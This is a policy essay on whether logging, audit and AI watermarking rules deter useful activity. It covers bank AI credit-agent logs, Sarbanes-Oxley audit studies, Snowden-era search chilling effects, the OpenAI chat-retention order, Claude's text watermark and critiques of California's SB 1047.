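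Bankers have often evaded the record-keeping rule. In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay the SEC $125 million because its staff had discussed business on WhatsApp and in personal texts and emails that the firm had not kept. By the end of 2024, similar cases had cost the industry more than $2 billion. The bankers were still discussing business, so this was concealment rather than a chilling effect. If a bank records every prompt, its staff may likewise paste work into chatbots on their own phones.

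From 2011, the main document on banks' models was the supervisory guidance SR 11-7. It asked banks to list their models, document them well enough for a newcomer to understand, and have each model tested by people who had not built it. A machine-learning model that predicts which borrowers will default had to go through all of this. The testing resembled an audit, although the testers could be the bank's own staff.

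Regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. They expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which issued it jointly, said that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", according to RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). The guidance still covers older kinds of AI but excludes generative AI and agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. Regulators called these "novel and rapidly evolving" and left them to each bank's general risk management. Regulators also plan to request information about these technologies, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance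 SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

A bank that tests its default model less thoroughly now has less to fear from its supervisor. It is less clear whether excluding generative AI from the guidance will encourage banks to use it. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the old guidance. A cautious bank may prefer following a tedious checklist to guessing what an examiner will ask about its chatbot.

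### What must an AI agent record before it refuses credit?

When an American lender refuses someone credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main rule, Regulation B, entitle that person to the principal reasons, which must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that rejected an applicant for a short credit history can't cite low income just because that was the nearest reason on a standard form.

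The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explained in a 2023 circular how this duty applied to lenders using AI. It withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with other guidance. But the duty is in Regulation B, and Guda and colleagues point out that the bureau's 2026 amendments left it unchanged. A careful lender therefore has the same legal exposure as before, with less help understanding it.

Guda and colleagues, who work for a consulting firm, helped to deploy AI agents that check the identities of people applying for a consumer credit product. At first the agents' logs were good enough for fixing bugs but useless for explaining a refusal. They showed what each software tool had done, but nobody could reliably connect those entries to a particular applicant. Guda and colleagues concluded that every entry must carry the applicant's case number, and that the entries for each case must together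 show:

- which version of the lender's policy the agent applied, and that the version was approved and in force at the time;
- which tools the agent used, what went in and came out, and whether it had permission to use them;
- that the system had removed personal details before sending data to an AI model;
- the decision and the factors behind it.

Before the decision takes effect, the software checks that the entries are complete and in an unbroken sequence. If something is missing, the case goes to a human reviewer, so a faulty log causes a delay instead of a refusal that nobody can explain. Guda and colleagues acknowledge that a complete log can still record a wrong decision. The factors a language model lists also may not be the ones that influenced it, and Regulation B requires the factors "actually" considered.

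To add the case numbers, the lender had to change and retest every tool. After that, tracing a case took little effort however large the log became, because the software could look up just that case number. The earlier process, which combined fixed rules with human review, handled about 100 cases a day and typically took two to three days per case. The agents settled about four in five cases on the same day.

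The human reviewers' records were no better than the agents'. The reviewers worked across several systems and left unstructured notes, so the lender could reconstruct the reasons for only some of their decisions. Internal auditors also found that the agents were demanding extra identity checks from customers whom a new policy had excused, because nobody had yet approved the policy for the agents' use. The lender kept the tool, and oversight caught a mistake that was inconveniencing customers. But a single project that went ahead can't show how many other lenders gave up after looking at the cost of changing their tools.

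The European Union's AI Act treats systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk and requires businesses that use them to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. Legislators have postponed these duties until December 2027, so it is too early to tell whether they have a chilling effect.

### Why did the SEC drop its rule on predictive analytics?

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule to stop brokers and investment advisers from using AI and similar technology to influence investors for the firm's benefit and at the investor's expense, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025). For example, a firm that earns money from each trade might use an app that learns which notifications make a customer trade most often, even when she would do better to leave her savings alone.

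Firms would have had to look for such conflicts of interest, eliminate or neutralise them, and keep records of doing so. The proposal went further than an oversight rule because telling the customer about a conflict would not have been enough. It also applied broadly, covering algorithms, models, correlation matrices and any "similar method or process" that predicts or guides investment behaviour, which could include an ordinary retirement calculator.

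The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade group, urged the SEC to withdraw the proposal. According to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*, it said the rule would impose broad compliance burdens, "potentially chilling innovation and impairing firms' ability to serve clients effectively". The worry is plausible because the rule's definition was so wide. A firm unsure whether the rule covered its retirement calculator might have taken the calculator down, depriving savers of a harmless tool. But the quoted sentence combines compliance costs with a chilling effect, as the Chamber of Commerce did in New York, and includes no estimate of either.

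The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), says only that the SEC "does not intend to issue final rules with respect to these proposals" and would issue a new proposal if it changed its mind. ACA Global's *SEC Withdraws 14 Rule Proposals from Its Agenda* confirms that the SEC offered no commentary on the decision. When asked about it, the SEC said it was "getting back to" its roots, according to a law firm's summary, Shufirm's *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations*.

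The SEC's explanation therefore doesn't match the trade group's objection. The SEC did not say that the rule would have deterred useful tools, or that it had found evidence of this. It withdrew 13 other proposals the same day, on subjects including cybersecurity and the safekeeping of clients' assets, many of them from the tenure of its previous chair, Gary Gensler. The simplest explanation is that new leadership was dropping its predecessor's agenda. The new leaders may also have agreed with the industry about innovation, but opponents of AI rules can't cite the withdrawal as a finding in their favor. Because the rule never took effect, nobody can measure its effects.

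### What did the Sarbanes-Oxley audits cost?

Much better evidence comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires a public company's managers to assess its internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. One such control is requiring two people to approve each large payment. The section also requires an outside auditor to report on the managers' assessment.

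The SEC introduced these duties in stages, which gave researchers something close to an experiment. Companies with a public float (the value of shares held by outside investors) of at least $75 million had to comply from 2004, while smaller companies could wait. Companies just above and just below the threshold are probably similar, so a difference that appears between them after 2004 may be an effect of Section 404.

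Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used this threshold and found that the section made companies report their earnings more conservatively, as Congress had intended. But it also imposed costs and, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies. An earlier version of the study found that small companies' audit fees doubled in the first year of compliance. Share prices should reflect both the section's costs and the benefits that shareholders expect from better accounts, so the fall in value suggests that the section cost those shareholders more than it benefited them. The fall doesn't measure benefits to lenders, or to investors in other companies that a fraud might have damaged.

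Supporters expected the costs to fall as companies and auditors gained experience. McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues tested this for companies with floats between $25 million and $125 million, as they explain on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. From 2004 to 2015, companies subject to the outside audit paid 50% more in audit fees than exempt ones, and their overheads were 25% higher. These gaps shrank in 2009 and 2010 but returned once regulators began checking the auditors' work more strictly.

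A more recent estimate is lower. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, examined 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it (*Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, 2025). One biotechnology company expected its fees to double to $1 million, with another $400,000 in internal costs. Smaller companies pay less in total but more relative to their size.

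### Did companies stay small to avoid the audit?

A company can avoid this kind of audit by staying below the threshold. In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008) looked for companies doing so. They compared exempt companies with audited ones worth less than $150 million, before and after the Act. The audited companies made a useful comparison because they could not regain an exemption by shrinking slightly; they had to fall below $25 million in both revenue and float for two years in a row.

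After the Act, exempt companies became 8.5 percentage points more likely to remain below the $75 million threshold, relative to the comparison group. The companies closest to the threshold, with floats of at least $45 million, also cut their investment by 3.3% of total assets compared with smaller exempt companies. They became more likely to pay cash to shareholders, and the number of shares held by outsiders fell by about 4%.

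Some companies seem to have manipulated the test. The SEC measured each company's float on a single day at the end of the second quarter of its financial year. In that quarter, exempt companies released a larger share of bad news and were less likely to report a rise in earnings, both of which tend to lower the share price. Their earnings then rebounded more than usual in the third quarter. The bad-news result comes from only 175 company-quarters, but it is consistent with the other results.

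For a company with $60 million in assets, a cut equal to 3.3% of assets would mean investing about $2 million less. The company keeps that money or gives it to shareholders, so it loses only the profit the investment would have made. Even so, this is closer to a measured chilling effect than anything opponents of the medical or court rules produced.

Gao and colleagues could not tell why managers wanted to avoid the section. Some may have thought the audit a waste of shareholders' money, while others may have been protecting benefits they could take while controls were weak, such as generous expenses that nobody checked. Growth lost for the first reason is an unintended harm. Shareholders also lose when a manager gives up growth for the second reason, but in that case the manager who fears the audit is the kind it was meant to expose.

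The exemption also gave companies part of their reason to stay small, since a company would not stay at $74 million to avoid an audit if it faced the same audit at that size. Removing the exemption would have ended this incentive but imposed the full cost on every small company, including those with no prospect of growing past the threshold. Increasing duties gradually with size would give companies less reason to stop at a particular point.

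### Did audited companies take fewer risks?

In theory, the audit could also discourage companies that do comply from taking risks. A risky new project can strain a company's controls. If the company then has to report a serious weakness in them, its share price may fall or its investors may sue, so a nervous manager might avoid the project. Early research seemed to support this theory, as it found that American companies cut investment after the Act relative to British and Canadian ones.

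Albuquerque and Zhu (2018), in *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?*, re-examined that result and found that the decline had begun in 1999, well before the Act. They then compared 455 American companies on either side of the $75 million threshold from 2002 to 2005, sorting them by their float in 2002, before anyone knew where the threshold would be. Investment increased more at companies that had to comply than at those that did not. The companies that had to comply did not hoard cash, and their share prices did not become less volatile, as might have happened if managers had become timid. They also got larger bank loans with less collateral, presumably because lenders trusted their accounts more.

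These findings and those of Gao and colleagues may reflect the same gap, though they seem to conflict. Albuquerque and Zhu's comparison group was companies that stayed below $75 million from 2002 to 2004. If some of those companies invested less in order to stay small, the audited companies would look more adventurous by comparison even if they hadn't changed. Gao and colleagues' results support this reading, since the smaller exempt companies, which had little reason to worry about the threshold, changed their investment about as much as the audited companies did. The loan terms are harder to explain this way and remain good evidence of a benefit.

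Section 404 may have reduced innovation even where it did not reduce investment. Huasheng Gao and Jin Zhang (2018) used the same threshold and found that companies subject to the section obtained fewer patents, and that their patents received fewer citations from other patents. The decline was greater among companies short of money and those at high risk of lawsuits. The greater decline among companies at risk of lawsuits would fit with managers fearing the consequences of exposure as well as the auditor's bill. But Albuquerque and Zhu found that companies short of money invested more after the section took effect, so the evidence on these companies conflicts.

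### Were the accounts more reliable?

An audit that deters some growth could still be worthwhile if it prevents enough false accounting. McCallen and colleagues found no evidence that the outside audit made accounts more reliable or warnings about weak controls more informative. From 2007, managers of the exempt companies still had to assess their own controls, so the study measured what the outside audit added to that assessment, not the value of the controls themselves.

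The Government Accountability Office's evidence is more mixed. Exempt companies made 62% of all corrections to published accounts in 2023, but many of them are young and might make more mistakes with or without an auditor. In SEC figures for 2014 to 2016, small exempt companies made serious corrections at about the same rate as mid-sized audited ones (2.5% a year versus 2.7%). The rate was 4% for "emerging growth" companies, a mostly younger group that is also exempt.

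Auditors often miss problems. One study found that only 34% of companies that later had to correct their accounts had received an adverse opinion on their controls beforehand. However, investors seem to value the assurance. Several studies found signs that emerging growth companies that used the lighter rules available to them got worse terms when selling shares, because buyers knew less about them.

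### Why did Congress and the SEC keep adding exemptions?

In 2010, Congress made the exemption from the outside audit permanent for companies below $75 million. In 2012 it exempted emerging growth companies for up to five years, and in 2020 the SEC exempted companies with floats below $700 million if their revenue was under $100 million. Biotechnology companies, which can spend years developing a drug before they sell anything, were among those the SEC wanted to help. One such company expected to save about $1 million in 2020 and said it would spend the money on research.

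In May 2026 the SEC proposed to go much further, requiring the outside audit only for companies with a public float of at least $2 billion (Goodwin, *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies*, 2026). The SEC estimates that 80.8% of companies filing on domestic forms would be exempt, but that they account for only 6.5% of the total public float (Hunton, *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*). That is a reasonable argument for exempting them, since the audits cost small companies the most relative to their size and protect relatively little of investors' money. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objected in a letter to the SEC that the proposal would change lighter treatment from temporary help for new companies into the permanent default.

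Supporters of exemptions also hope to encourage private companies to go public. At a House hearing on the Act, Representative Ann Wagner asked whether its most burdensome provisions were "merely discouraging companies from ever going public", as Ho reports in *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*. The Government Accountability Office found that the 2012 exemptions had an unclear effect on the number of new listings. The threshold studies cannot show whether the provisions discourage companies from going public, because they include only companies that were already public.

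### What does widespread AI use in banks show?

Financial firms have adopted AI widely despite these duties. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of responding firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022. The figure was 94% among international banks. British rules differ from American ones, but they also require extensive records. Firms did report feeling constrained by regulation, most of all by data protection rules.

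Adoption on this scale is strong evidence against the claim that record-keeping makes AI not worth using. But the duties may still deter some uses. A bank counts as a user whether it has one AI tool or a hundred, and it may have dropped useful ideas because they were too hard to document.

Large banks can also spread the cost of logging over more applications than small lenders can. Suppose AI saves $20 on each credit application, and a proper logging system costs $500,000 a year to run. A bank with 500,000 applications a year pays $1 for each and keeps most of the saving. A lender with 10,000 pays $50 for each, so it loses $30 on each one. The small lender could buy the system from a vendor that spreads the cost over many customers, and a new lender can design its tools to keep proper logs from the start, which avoids the rebuilding that Guda and colleagues describe. If neither option is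 cheap enough, the small lender will do without AI or never open.

Guda and colleagues' figure of "four in five" cases settled on the same day leaves out about one in nine legitimate applicants, who never became cases because they could not use the automated system. Security rules required a working phone number and an email address, and these applicants lacked at least one. Building another route for them would have cost more than the product could support. A survey of existing banks likewise leaves out any lender that never opened because of record-keeping costs.

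## Do people use AI less when their use is recorded or marked?

A chatbot's records might deter customers as well as the company, because they can include what a customer asked about her marriage, her health or her chances in court. A bank's records, by contrast, mostly concern its own decisions.

The best evidence on whether people hold back when they may be recorded predates modern chatbots. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme for collecting data from Google, Microsoft and other internet companies. The surveillance was years old, but most people first heard of it that month, so researchers could compare what people read and searched for before and after.

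### Did people avoid sensitive Wikipedia articles?

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose articles that matched terrorism keywords on a Department of Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Anyone may lawfully read them. He then fitted one straight line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after:

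V = a + b·t + c·A + d·s

V is the number of views in a month, t is the month number, A is 0 before the leaks and 1 after them, and s is the number of months since the leaks. c is the sudden drop, and d is the change in the trend.

Penney removed the article on Hamas because two wars in Gaza had sent huge numbers of readers to it. Views of the other 47 articles dropped by about 694,000 in June 2013, or just under 25%. They had been rising by about 41,000 a month and afterwards fell by about 26,000 a month. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also dropped by 15% that June, so only about 10 percentage points of the fall were specific to these articles.

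Penney also compared the 30 most privacy-sensitive articles with articles on less worrying subjects. Views of the sensitive articles dropped by about 26%, while views of articles about infrastructure, such as "Bridge", dropped by 2%. The comparison with articles about domestic security agencies is less clear, because their views dropped by 19% in one analysis and by 7% in another that corrected for similarities between neighbouring months. Penney treats both drops as showing little effect because neither was statistically significant. But the difference between the sensitive articles and the security-agency articles could be as small as 7 percentage points or as large as 18, depending on the analysis.

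Wikipedia's parent organisation later used these findings in a lawsuit against the NSA, and the government hired a statistician to challenge them. Salzberg (2019), in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, pointed out that 35 of the 48 articles had their busiest month before May 2013. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a news story can produce a peak in any month, whether or not readers later stay away. He also objected that only half of the months fell inside the model's 95% confidence interval. Such an interval normally shows how uncertain the trend line is, so it doesn't have to contain most of the individual months. Penney (2019), in *Second Penney Declaration*, replied that studies of this kind normally use combined data, and that a few popular articles stretched the scale of Salzberg's graph so far that most of the others were invisible.

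Salzberg had better objections. The model allows for only one change, in June 2013, so an earlier decline would look like an effect of the leaks, and combined views of the 47 articles had peaked in April. The most-read articles were about Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan, and their readership presumably depends on the news. When he added figures for July 2015 to November 2018, he found no long-term decline from the level before the leaks, which undermines Penney's suggestion that the effect might be permanent.

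Part of the gradual decline may come from readers switching to phones. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) notes that Penney counted only desktop views of the 47 articles, at a time when readers were moving to mobile devices. His figures for Wikipedia as a whole covered all platforms. The 47 articles could therefore seem to lose readers who had only changed devices, but this shift would not easily produce a sudden drop in one month.

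### Did people change what they searched for?

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) examined Google searches in the United States and its ten largest trading partners during 2013. The 282 search terms came from the Department of Homeland Security's list, a list of embarrassing subjects volunteers suggested, and Google's 50 top searches of the year. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get them into trouble with the government, their family or a friend. The researchers compared weekly changes in searches for terms the workers had rated as more risky and less risky.

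Searches for terms that seemed likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10% after the leaks, while searches for the other terms rose slightly. Outside the United States, people also searched less for terms that might cause trouble with a friend. Searches did not fall similarly after the same date in 2012, so the time of year is an unlikely explanation. Few people seem to have switched to a more private search engine, since DuckDuckGo, the best known, had only 0.4% of Google's traffic at the end of 2013.

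The size of the fall is uncertain. Penney cites a figure of 5% from the same research, while *Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (Penney, 2018) gives 4% for the version published in 2017. Google releases only an index from 0 to 100, so nobody outside the company can count the missing searches. The comparison terms also included the top searches of 2013. Searches for a name that became famous that autumn would rise after June whatever the NSA did, which would widen the gap between the comparison terms and the riskier ones. Repeating the test on 2012 data would not reveal this problem. But it can't explain the whole gap, because searches for the riskier terms fell outright.

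Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that some people avoided lawful reading once they knew the government might be watching. The effect was perhaps 5% to 10% on the most sensitive subjects, and it is unclear how long it lasted. Penney acknowledges that a study of Microsoft's Bing search engine found that changes in behaviour "faded quickly".

Surveys give higher numbers. In a 2015 Pew Research Center survey, 17% of Americans who had heard of the surveillance said they had at least somewhat changed how they used search engines. That figure counts people rather than searches, and someone who now avoids a single subject may still search as often as before.

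A logging duty for AI might therefore have a chilling effect that doesn't show up in the total number of users. For example, a woman who uses a chatbot every day for recipes and spreadsheets might keep doing so but stop asking it about her drinking.

### What happened when a court made OpenAI keep deleted chats?

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep all the ChatGPT output it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally erased deleted and temporary chats within 30 days, and the newspapers suing it feared this would destroy evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. The order covered consumer accounts, including paid ones, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or the version for universities. OpenAI's obligation to keep newly deleted chats ended in late September 2025.

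That November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers' lawyers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had objected that almost none of the chats were relevant to the case, and that handing them over would invade the privacy of people not involved in it.

OpenAI also made an argument about candour. After the first order, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an "AI privilege" and said that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. The law protects those conversations partly because people who fear exposure leave out embarrassing facts and then get worse advice. Similarly, a man who doesn't tell a chatbot how much he drinks may get dangerous advice about a painkiller.

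OpenAI had its own reasons to keep possible evidence of copyright infringement away from the newspapers, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. The first order was also more worrying than its limited scope suggests, because it affected the chats that users probably most wanted to keep private. OpenAI already stored ordinary chats until users deleted them, so the order changed only what happened to chats they had deleted or marked as temporary.

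One user who tried to join the case compared the order to a nationwide mass surveillance programme. Wang rejected the comparison because a private company was keeping the data for a lawsuit and the government was not collecting it. This difference also makes the Snowden studies a limited guide to ChatGPT use. Someone who reads about dirty bombs may fear becoming a suspect, but the newspapers' lawyers had no interest in any particular user.

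No published study appears to have measured whether people used ChatGPT less, or asked it fewer sensitive questions, after either order. OpenAI could have looked for an effect by comparing deleted and temporary chats on consumer accounts with those on Enterprise accounts, which the order did not cover. Without such figures, OpenAI's argument about candour is plausible but untested.

### Are conversations with a chatbot privileged?

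*United States v. Heppner* (2026) gave people a more specific reason to worry. Federal prosecutors had charged Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, with fraud. After learning he was under investigation, he used Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot, to prepare reports on how he might defend himself, and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents found the reports when they searched his home.

In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could use the documents Heppner had created with Claude. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, and that Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy warned users that the company might disclose their chats to the authorities. Giving the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. They were also not protected as preparation for a trial, because his lawyers had not asked him to write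 them. Rakoff suggested that he might have ruled differently if they had.

The *Heppner* ruling did not require anyone to record anything, and a shorter retention period at Anthropic would not have helped Heppner, because the agents found his own copies. The ruling may still deter people from using AI. Someone with a lawyer can keep using it by asking the lawyer first or by using a tool that the law firm controls. Someone who can't afford a lawyer has neither option, although the Colorado ruling in *Morgan v. V2X* gives unrepresented litigants in civil cases some protection. No one has measured how people changed their use of chatbots after *Heppner*.

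### Does it matter who can read the record?

Suppose a father asks a chatbot whether his drinking is damaging his liver. The company that runs the chatbot receives the question anyway, and if he distrusts that company he can choose another. A regulator checking whether the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice could read thousands of such conversations without knowing who wrote them. In a custody dispute, his former wife's lawyer would want that conversation with his name on it. If hackers published the records, his employer and neighbours could read them too.

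A logging duty meant to serve the regulator could therefore deter him because other people could read the logs too. The regulator adds little to L, his expected legal exposure, while his former wife's lawyer could add a lot. The newspapers suing OpenAI would add an amount somewhere in between, since they were opposing OpenAI rather than its users and received chats without names. But removing names doesn't always make a conversation anonymous, because people tell chatbots where they work and what their children are called.

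The European Union's AI Act has narrower logging requirements than the order against OpenAI. They apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. These systems must automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working. The companies that supply and use them must keep the logs they control, and authorities can ask to see them. For systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, the log must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

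A log for a tool that ranks job applicants might record which version ran, when it ran and what score it gave each person. These duties usually wouldn't cover the father's question about his liver, because a health question alone doesn't make a general chatbot high-risk.

| | EU AI Act's logging duties | 2025 order against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems | High-risk ones | ChatGPT consumer accounts and some services for developers |
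| What the company keeps | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Chats that it would have deleted |
| For how long | At least six months | No end date when issued |
| Main reader | Authorities and the companies themselves | Lawyers for the newspapers, through a sample |

Companies must keep the logs for at least six months, but European data protection law also forbids them to keep personal data longer than they need it. The logging duties have not yet taken effect. Once they do, an opponent in a lawsuit could demand these logs too, but the logs would contain less information if companies recorded events and scores instead of whole conversations.

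### How does a watermark in text work?

A watermark can reveal that someone used AI, though it stores nothing about the conversation. The AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. Anthropic published a notice about its watermarking plans on 10 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026). It gave the details four days later in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026).

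Claude writes by choosing words, or parts of words, one at a time from a list of candidates. Often several would work equally well, such as "big" and "large", and a random number decides which one it uses. With the watermark, that number comes from a secret key and the previous few words. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it. This is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

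Suppose ordinary writing matches the key in half of such choices by chance, and Claude's writing matches it in 60%. In a passage with 100 choices, a human writer would get 60 or more matches about once in 35 passages, so accusing anyone on that evidence would be reckless. With 400 choices, a human writer would get 240 or more matches only about once in 25,000 passages.

The watermark is strongest in long texts that Claude wrote freely. It is weak in computer code and factual statements, where few word choices would be correct. If Claude only fixes the grammar in someone's essay, there may be too few changes to detect. A translation carries the full watermark, because Claude chose every word. The watermark does not identify the user, and it can't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

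In a test by Google DeepMind, users of its Gemini chatbot rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers about the same. This is good evidence that watermarking doesn't spoil the text, but it doesn't show how people behave when they know that others may be able to detect their use of AI.

### Do honest users bear the cost?

Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, argues that people use AI less when their use is marked. He thinks the EU was worried about deepfakes, a threat he considers overblown, but has instead given people who dislike all AI a way to accuse anyone who uses it. He has no sympathy for users who are angry that they can no longer cheat, but he is concerned about people who use AI responsibly, for instance to review a draft they wrote themselves. He objects that a watermark reduces all these uses to the question "did this use AI at all."

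Masnick also blames Anthropic for some of the harm. The EU's code of practice, which around 190 organisations have signed, does not require marks on text that an AI only translated, spellchecked or tidied up, but Anthropic marks that too. Anthropic also applies the watermark worldwide. It says it has no lasting way to limit the watermark by region, a claim Masnick finds hard to believe. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* notes that users cannot turn it off. If the watermark deters a freelancer in Ohio with no European readers, both the law and Anthropic's choices are partly responsible.

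Masnick's argument is most convincing for translation. Suppose an engineer writes a report in Polish and has Claude translate it into English. The ideas and the work are hers, but a detector would give the same result as if Claude had invented the whole report. The experiments on the disclosure penalty suggest that some readers would then think less of her.

For other uses, a watermark is better targeted than the declarations that Canada's Federal Court required, which exposed the few people who obeyed the rule. A watermark also marks the work of people who would never have declared anything. It leaves plenty of evidence in ten pages of unedited Claude text, but little or none when someone only asks Claude to correct her commas. A determined cheat can remove the watermark by rewriting every word, but doing so uses up much of the time saved.

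The risk to honest users also depends on who can check for the watermark. Anthropic limited access to its detector at first. Those with access included selected businesses that needed to check their own Claude output, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. A suspicious client could not simply paste in a freelancer's report. Anthropic plans to widen access, which would make Masnick's worry more realistic.

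### Did people leave Claude because of the watermark?

Some Claude users cancelled their subscriptions over a new AI watermark. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) reports that by 14 August dozens of people had posted on X that they were cancelling, and that Business Insider spoke to four of them. One gave up a plan that costs at least $100 a month. Anthropic said it had seen no overall increase in cancellations. That is the company's own account and covers only the first few days, but dozens of posts are too few to show a general decline.

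Some of the customers worried about clients, employers or universities that restrict AI-generated work. If a freelancer cancelled because they were secretly using AI against a client's rules, that is closer to intended deterrence than to a chilling effect. Others feared suspicion over permitted uses. Ubergizmo's *Claude AI faces wave of cancellations over new invisible watermark feature* (2026) describes software engineers who thought a watermark might raise doubts about who wrote their code, even if Claude had only checked its syntax. Anthropic's explanation suggests this would rarely happen, because code carries so little of the watermark. Fear based on a misunderstanding can still stop someone from using a tool, but a clearer explanation would then help more than a change in the law.

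At least one cancellation looks like a protest. A user who announced that he was leaving called it "the right thing to do", as people often say of a boycott. The timing also fits protest or anticipation better than a reaction to using watermarked text. Anthropic said on 14 August that future Claude models would carry the watermark, so most people who had already cancelled had probably never received any watermarked text.

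People who cancel a subscription may also keep using AI. Suppose 100 people cancel, and 60 move to a rival, 25 switch to Claude's free version and 15 stop using AI for writing. Anthropic loses 100 subscriptions, but at most 15 people have given up a useful practice, and fewer if some of them were breaking a client's rules. Neither the posts on X nor Anthropic's statement shows how many of the people who actually cancelled fall into each group.

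People who switch to a rival may not avoid watermarks for long. Masnick notes that Google already appears to mark Gemini's text in a similar way, and Anthropic says that other major developers will add watermarks too. People who want unmarked text could then keep using AI, by rewriting what a chatbot gives them or running an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) without a watermark, or they could stop using AI to write.

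## Have transparency and audit rules held back the release of AI models?

While a watermark or a court declaration deters users one at a time, a rule that deterred a developer from releasing a model would affect everyone who might have used it. Critics predicted that California's Senate Bill 1047 would have this kind of chilling effect when the state legislature was considering it in 2024.

The bill applied to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and identified them by the computing power used in training and a training cost above $100 million. A developer had to take reasonable care that its model would not cause or enable a catastrophe, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage. If the developer failed to do so and people got hurt, the state's attorney general could sue. The bill also had oversight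 rules that required developers to publish a safety plan, report safety incidents and hire an outside auditor every year.

### Why did open-weight developers fear SB 1047?

The opponents included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator and Meta's chief scientist, Yann LeCun, according to Fortune (2024). Many worried most about open-weight models, because anyone can change and share them.

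Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made the best-known version of the argument in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (2024). She objected that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable alongside whoever misused it. Because no developer can predict every use of a model, she argued, developers would "pull back and act defensively". She also objected to the bill's required "kill switch", because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody might shut down. She accepted that universities' own models were too small for the bill to cover, but she feared that students and researchers would have fewer models to study.

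Other critics focused on what third parties might do to a model after its release. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the industry group Chamber of Progress, quotes Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation as saying that open-source developers would "assume indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training of their model". The libertarian magazine Reason predicted that developers would keep their models closed to avoid lawsuits.

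Suppose a company expects to gain $5 million in goodwill and free improvements from publishing a model's weights. If an audit and paperwork cost $600,000, it still has good reason to publish. But a 1% chance of a $600 million judgment against it over someone's altered copy adds an expected cost of $6 million, so the company keeps the weights private. A company that runs the model on its own servers faces much less of this risk because it can watch for misuse and cut off a dangerous customer.

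The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng also objected to the paperwork in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. He pointed out that developers would have to describe the harms their model might cause, and certify under penalty of perjury that they had complied, even though leading researchers disagree about what those harms are. Small teams might have to pay an auditor to check them against an unclear standard. He added that a jury could decide years later that safeguards which had seemed sensible were unreasonable. Some developers, he wrote, would "simply refrain from releasing cutting-edge AI products".

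Ng therefore also feared the reporting and audit provisions, but mostly because of the penalties attached to them. A developer who could be jailed for a mistake on a signed form has far more to fear than one who would only have to correct it. The auditor's fee is an ordinary compliance cost, though a volunteer project with no revenue might still be unable to afford it.

An open letter to Governor Gavin Newsom with 228 signatories, many of them academics, warned of a "downstream chilling effect" on investment, small businesses and open-source development.

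### How did the bill's supporters reply?

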